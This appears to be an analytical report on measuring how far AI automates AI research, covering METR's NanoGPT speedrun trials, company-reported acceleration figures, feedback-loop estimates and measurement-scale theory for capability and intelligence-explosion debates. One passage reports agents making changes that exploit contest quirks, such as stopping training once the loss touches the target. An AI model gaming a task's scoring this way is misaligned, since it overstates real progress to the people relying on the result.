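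RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, had already plotted the scores of agents and people against time and money, and its curves crossed in the same way. It didn't use the crossing point to measure an agent's ability. The crossing point disappears if agents outperform people at every budget, and even before that, it becomes unstable when the curves have similar slopes.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

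METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed log-loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the loss and the hardware stay the same, the contest measures efficiency without a scale for capability. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

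METR first estimated how much work it takes people to cut training time by a further 1%. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken them 142 hours. A Claude model also estimated the hours behind every record, and METR scaled its estimates up to match the interviews. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two methods agree fairly well only because METR used the interviews to correct the model's estimates.

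The records probably took more work than METR estimated. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, or 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. By comparison, the six records in the interviews took an average of only 24 hours each. METR's estimate also leaves out the work behind any published research that contributors used.

The labour needed for a 1% speed-up was surprisingly stable, staying about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the law of motion for research, this implies a β near 0, meaning that ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Early in the contest, each 1% speed-up had cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting techniques that others had already developed.

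METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise in the timings, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. By METR's estimate of human costs, people would have made training about 4% faster for $10,000.

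The agents compare better with people on speed than on cost. Since January 2025, people had found improvements worth 1.5% about every eight days on average, and METR's runs lasted five days. But if the apple-picking model is right, the agents couldn't have kept up that pace by starting again.

Some of the agents' improvements were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Other changes depended on quirks of the contest, such as stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

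The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When human work is expensive, the curves cross after the agent has almost stopped improving, so the horizon is roughly the agent's total improvement multiplied by the human cost of a 1% improvement. When it is cheap, they cross during the agent's early progress. Cutting the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 therefore cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by 96% and puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

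METR counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but ignored the cost of human contributors' chips because they had spent so little on them. Cheaper experiments would probably not change the horizons much, since the agents' gains had levelled off. At least one earlier record had come from an AI, which may have left fewer easy improvements for the agents to find. Starting from an older record would have avoided this, but when METR tried it, the models seemed to have memorized improvements that people had made later.

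METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on the speedrun, which had taken about $250,000 of human effort. The result doesn't cover people working with AI, which is how most researchers use AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also notes that METR didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar test with a much easier starting point. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

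How large this progress looks depends on the scale:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | Skilled person | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the original code | 3× | 4× | 52× |
| Doublings of speed | 1.6 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Running time saved | 67% | 75% | 98% |

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the original code could be improved, and that it doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. In the speedrun, people had made training more than 30 times as fast before METR's agents began.

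A second series, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, tracks how much of the company's research AI carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude "leads" a task at AL4, when it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

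Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The measure also has a threshold, so it can jump like an exact-match benchmark score. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a fairly small improvement in Claude could have raised much of it to AL4.

OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The rise is evidence of how much research compute OpenAI is willing to devote to AI labour, but not of how much that labour produces.

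In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

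Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%. Cunningham and colleagues cite these figures among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the models won only about 20% of the time.

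### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, between 1.4 and 2 times.

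People often misjudge their own gains from AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below four. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. There is still some reason to think the gains are substantial. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

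A real fourfold gain in labour would speed up AI progress by less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour and compute can replace each other moderately well, four times as much labour raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If some of that work is duplicated (a λ of 0.6), progress would initially be about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about their own output even though the company found no sustained twofold acceleration.

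The rise in the share of work that Claude leads is also less dramatic when converted into time. If that 26% of the work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much. AI help with the remaining work would raise that figure, but checking the output takes time. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Some of the extra work may also not be good enough to use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, but they show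 that an agent can do all the engineering without producing acceptable research. Similarly, METR found that maintainers of ordinary software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Agents have done much better on a research problem with a clear score. Anthropic had them work on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that money would pay for 120 hours of human work, and the two researchers would have worked about 80 hours if they were full-time. On this problem, agents were apparently still ahead at a budget more than five times Opus 4.8's horizon on the speedrun.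 However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results as showing that the length of real research tasks its models can handle has stayed flat. This is consistent with the growth in OpenAI's use of AI, because researchers can give agents many more tasks of the same length. It is also consistent with rapid progress on METR's time horizon, which is measured on tidier tasks with automatic scoring. But if the work left for people is mainly longer or less well-defined tasks, a flat horizon on real research would limit how much the whole process could speed up.

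### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen by about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold rise in research effort.

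The 9% figure corresponds to a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. It assumes that the fourfold gain applies to all research effort and that the gain came evenly over the 16 points, both of which are doubtful. The table shows how the result changes without these assumptions, with the other values in the calculation kept the same. Only the first figure is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

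| What rose fourfold | Evenly over 16 points | All in the last 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| All research effort | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Labour only, at a third of research effort | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of research, so the loop is probably weaker than their estimate. They also think the benefit from each extra point has been increasing, so an average since early 2025 could understate the loop's current strength. Another weakness is that the staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain is for Opus 4.8.

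A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In the model, if human labour and compute for research keep growing steadily, efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as it would without the loop. That would be 2.3 times as fast for a strength of 0.56 and 1.2 times as fast for a strength of 0.19. Growth would stay exponential in both cases, but it would fade if labour and compute stopped growing.

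The best estimate is therefore that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, but the evidence is thin. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, for example because more contributors work in parallel. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that research has become more productive. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If it doubled that number and progress sped up, the extra labour alone could be the cause. The paper reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a sequence of systems in which each helps to build a successor that can make further improvements more efficiently.

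AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues had to assume that this was still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of experiments is unlikely to be holding back research now. If it would achieve almost nothing, even a large gain in AI labour might do little to strengthen the feedback loop.

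## Is any capability metric privileged?

No metric is right for every question. A test score usually shows which of two models is better at the test, but a ranking doesn't give the size of a gain, so it can't show whether returns are diminishing, meaning that later gains are smaller than earlier ones. Some measures have meaningful units, such as hours of human work or dollars, but they measure something narrower than capability.

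### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they had different ideas of what measurement is. In response, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

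| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any swap of labels | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

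According to Stevens, a scale isn't even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values. A leaderboard that only ranks models is therefore ordinal. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, score 40, 60 and 70. The gains are 20 points and then 10, so returns per tenfold increase in compute seem to diminish. Raising each score to the fourth power gives about 2.6, 13.0 and 24.0 million. The ranking is the same, but the gains are now about 10.4 million and then 11.1 million, so returns seem to grow.

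If a score rises with compute as y = f(C), replacing each score y with g(f⁻¹(y)) makes it rise as g(C), for any increasing function g. This replacement keeps the scores in the same order, so a ranking alone can't determine the shape of returns to compute.

A test score can be on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers but only on an ordinal scale as a measure of ability. A model that answers 80 questions correctly has answered twice as many as one that answers 40, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability. Even the order can be doubtful. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that there may be little theoretical basis for ordering attributes as varied as capability and robustness, and complains that AI evaluation rarely draws on measurement theory.

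Stevens didn't want to forbid researchers from averaging ordinal scores, because the averages often lead to useful results. Statisticians have still found his categories too rigid, and Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* criticises software that uses them to guide the choice of analysis. But the arithmetic of the fourth-power example holds whether or not one accepts his rules. Anyone who says returns are diminishing needs a reason to prefer the original scores to the transformed ones.

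### How to establish equal steps

We can show that units of length are equal by laying objects end to end. Two one-metre rods reach as far as one two-metre rod, so the second metre is as long as the first. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that sensations can't be combined in this way. Abilities can't be either, because nobody can join two weak models and know that the result has exactly twice the ability of one.

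Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, assumed in 1860 that every just noticeable difference between two sounds is an equal step in loudness. On this assumption, loudness rises linearly with the logarithm of the sound's intensity. Elo ratings involve a similar choice, because they treat every doubling of the odds of winning as an equal step.

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that researchers don't have to assume equal steps. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, uses the combined effect of two factors on a third. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the temperature and pressure of a gas together determine its volume. If the volumes follow certain patterns as temperature and pressure vary, researchers can construct scales for both factors without first having a way to measure volume.

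For AI, the two factors could be the ability of the model and the easiness of the test, with the success rate as their combined effect. Suppose three models get these results:

| Model | Hard test | Medium test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 75% |

Model A scores 30% on the medium test and model B scores 30% on the hard one, so the easier test exactly offsets the gap in ability between A and B. It also offsets the gap between B and C, because B scores 60% on the medium test and C scores 60% on the hard one. The two gaps are therefore equal. On the hard test B leads A by 20 points and C leads B by 30, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends only on which success rates match.

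The method works only if the models come in the same order on every test and the tests come in the same order of difficulty for every model. The results must also meet a condition for any three models A, B and C and any three tests X, Y and Z. If A does at least as well on Y as B does on X, and B does at least as well on Z as C does on Y, then A must do at least as well on Z as C does on X. There must also be enough models and tests to fill the gaps between them.

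AI benchmarks often break these conditions. Anthropic's models can be ahead on a coding test and behind on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken. Even the equation behind the Epoch index breaks the conditions, because it gives each benchmark its own slope. If two benchmarks have equal difficulty but slopes of 1 and 5, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27% on the first and 0.7% on the second, while a model one unit above scores 73% and 99.3%. The second benchmark is therefore harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. The index can still define equal steps, but they depend on the assumed logistic curve.

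The logarithm of METR's time horizon comes closer, because a single slope fits all models well. With a shared slope, success depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the model's horizon and the task's length, which is the additive form that Luce and Tukey's method requires. But models often fail some tasks and solve others of the same length, so the pattern holds only on average.

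Even a metric that met all the conditions wouldn't determine the shape of returns. Whenever a scale based on sums fits the data, one based on products fits equally well, because exponentiating the scores turns sums into products. If three players' Elo ratings rise in steps of 400 points, their relative strengths are 1, 10 and 100. Their games can show that the two gaps are equal, but not whether to record them as equal differences or equal ratios.

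The physicist Ernst Mach noticed a similar problem with thermometers. Different fluids expand unevenly relative to one another when heated, so two thermometers containing different fluids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses freezing and boiling water as examples of reference points that can define a scale. The Epoch index also fixes two reference points, but that doesn't make the steps between them equal.

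Realists about measurement reply that a quantity has a true value however people measure it, since otherwise it would make little sense to talk about measurement error. The history of temperature measurement gives them some support, because thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that doesn't depend on any particular fluid. A theory of capability might provide such a scale for AI, but nobody has one yet.

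### A metric that makes returns linear by definition

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) needed a measure for agents whose game scores improve unevenly. In Starpilot, for example, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of a level. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little additional skill.

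They therefore defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train any model in the same family to the same average score. If it takes at least 10^15 FLOP to train a model in the family to score 10, every agent in that family that scores 10 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, including one whose developers used ten times as much compute.

This is useful for deciding how to spend a training budget. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance followed a regular law in model size and the amount of play:

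I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. The equation gives the best model size for each compute budget. Rankings are enough to identify the best model, so the irregularity of the scores doesn't matter.

Intrinsic performance can't show whether returns to compute are diminishing. For agents trained as efficiently as possible, it equals the compute used to train them, so doubling the compute always doubles it. If a thousand times more compute raised the average score only from 19.9 to 20, intrinsic performance would still rise a thousandfold. Measuring a developer's lag in months has a similar limitation. It can show who is behind, but the leading developer always advances by one year per year, even if its models hardly improve.

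Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that intrinsic performance can't predict scores beyond those already observed. To do that, they looked for "natural performance metrics", which follow a simple law without being defined by compute. In CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as intrinsic performance to the power −0.40 in the easy version and −0.48 in the hard one. Halving the ratio took about 5.7 times as much compute in the easy version and 4.2 times in the hard one. Because the ratio isn't defined by compute, the experiment could have found different returns.

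### Five candidates

Developers train language models to lower log-loss, but that by itself only justifies using log-loss to rank models, since a model that minimises the loss L also minimises L³ or e^L. A better argument for log-loss is that the total loss on a long text is the sum of the losses on its parts, so nats add much as metres do. But nats measure surprise, and a fall of 0.1 nats can matter far more at one level of loss than at another. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't aim to lower this loss.

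Another candidate is whichever scale rises linearly with log compute, because it makes forecasting easier. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Elo ratings were much easier to predict than raw game scores. Elo might not have followed a straight line, whereas intrinsic performance had to. But this result is no reason to prefer Elo to strength, because the equivalent power law in strength makes exactly the same predictions. Zheng and colleagues also warn that Elo has no direct connection to the task, which makes it less informative when the rewards themselves are meaningful.

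The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a unit everyone understands, but a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. The measure also depends on how fast people work. If a new tool let them finish every task in half the time, an existing model's horizon would halve. If the tool saved the largest share of time on the longest tasks, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute would fall too, even though the models hadn't changed. The results also depend on which people are used for comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* notes that even large international school tests underrepresent the world's variation in education, which can distort claims about "human-level" AI.

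Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right metric reflects how much people value an improvement. They describe two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. That engineer eventually gains almost nothing from a better model, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to work on the longest possible tasks with a tolerable number of errors, and can keep gaining from larger models.

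Equal steps in capability can also be defined by a model's value to a buyer. Suppose a company has no preference between getting model B for certain and a coin toss between models A and C. In standard decision theory, B's value to that company is then halfway between those of A and C. Another company might value B much closer to A. Value is therefore the best basis for a particular buyer's decision, but each buyer can have a different scale, and that scale can change with the buyer's needs while the model stays the same.

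Research productivity has the strongest claim to being the privileged metric when the question is whether AI could speed up its own improvement, because it drives that feedback loop. It can also be measured in a sound unit, the compute that better algorithms save on a fixed task. But the claim doesn't extend to other questions, since other abilities can improve without strengthening the loop.

### Intelligence in the debate over a singularity

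Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion often need more than a ranking. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), argued that once machines are more intelligent than people, they could design still more intelligent machines, and so on. His argument relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

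Proportions are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Stevens thought psychologists didn't need to say what zero intelligence would be, because they used scales that were ordinal or at best close to interval. An IQ of 110 is 10% above an IQ of 100, but if psychologists had set the average at 200, the same 10-point difference would be 5%.

Diminishing gains are just as hard to interpret. Suppose successive generations of AI score 100, 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the last. The scores never reach 120, so progress seems to be running out. But if we score each generation by the reciprocal of its distance from 120, the same systems get 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, doubling every time without limit. We can't tell from either set of scores whether a system just below 120 is slightly better than a person or could do a century of research in a week.

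Chalmers partly avoids this problem by letting the argument use any capacity that helps a system create other systems with more of that capacity, as long as the capacity correlates with abilities people care about. The argument is then about something close to research productivity. The proportion still needs a unit, but the unit can come from what the systems produce instead of from an intelligence test.

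In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked what return a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. One of his examples is chess, where ratings rose roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Whether that is a poor return depends on whether one uses ratings or strength. It also differs from the return he asked about, because a chess program that wins more games is no better at designing chess programs.

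Yudkowsky also discussed a 1999 match in which Garry Kasparov narrowly beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A rating doesn't show how many weaker players it takes to match a stronger one. Estimating how many weak AI researchers could replace a strong one requires that kind of information.

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) uses the results from chess, Go and other fields to argue the opposite, that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear growth in intelligence. In chess and Go, the programs' improvement was linear in Elo rating but exponential in strength. Strength in both games still rose less than in proportion to compute, so one version of his point holds on that scale too. But in Hex, strength rose more than in proportion to compute, so even that version isn't a general rule.

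Thorstad's other arguments depend less on how anyone scores intelligence. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This too involves a choice of scale, since each researcher now adds a smaller share of a doubling but far more transistors. But there is good reason to count doublings here, because an explosion requires the growth rate to rise, and a rising need for researchers works against that. His arguments about bottlenecks and physical limits don't require a scale of intelligence.

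### What survives relabelling

According to the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, statements are of little use in science if their truth depends on the choice of scale. Several useful quantities in AI are the same on every scale, including the least compute needed to reach a given level of performance, the amount of inference compute that can replace a given amount of training compute without changing the score, and effective compute.

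Whether two improvements reinforce each other depends on the scale. Emadi (2026) warns in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that the choice of score can change how resources appear to interact. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems. A larger model solves 80%, the original model solves 80% if it has longer to think, and the larger model solves 92% if it has longer to think. Measured in percentage points, longer thinking helps the larger model less (12 points rather than 30), but it cuts the failure rate of both models by 60%.

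| Measure | Gain from either change alone | Gain from both | Apparent relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 42 | They partly overlap |
| Nines of reliability | 0.40 | 0.80 | They are independent |
| Odds of success | 3 | 10.5 | They reinforce each other |

A developer deciding whether to pay for both could reach different conclusions depending on which of the three rows they used. The useful comparison is between each option's cost and the value of the problems it solves.

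The same distinction applies to an intelligence explosion. Suppose intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dI/dt = I², with I = 1 at the start

The solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The same system can also be scored by K = 1 − 1/I. K rises whenever I rises, so the two scores rank systems in the same order. Substituting the solution gives K = t, a straight line.

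| Time | I | Logarithm of I | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

Progress looks explosive when measured by I but perfectly steady when measured by K. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) assumes as an axiom that multiplying a capability score by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't affect whether it shows an explosion. That is true, but it covers only the changes allowed on an interval scale. Converting I to K is not one of those changes, so the axiom leaves open why I is the right scale.

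K still shows whether an explosion occurs. If I grew exponentially instead, as I = e^t, K would equal 1 − e^(−t), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. I passes every finite level before t = 1 under the explosive equation, whereas under exponential growth it passes each level eventually but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Whether that difference matters depends on what systems at the higher levels can do and whether the equation still holds there.

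The date at which a system gains a particular ability doesn't change either. If a system needs an I of 10 to run a research project without help, it needs a K of 0.9, and it reaches both at t = 0.9.
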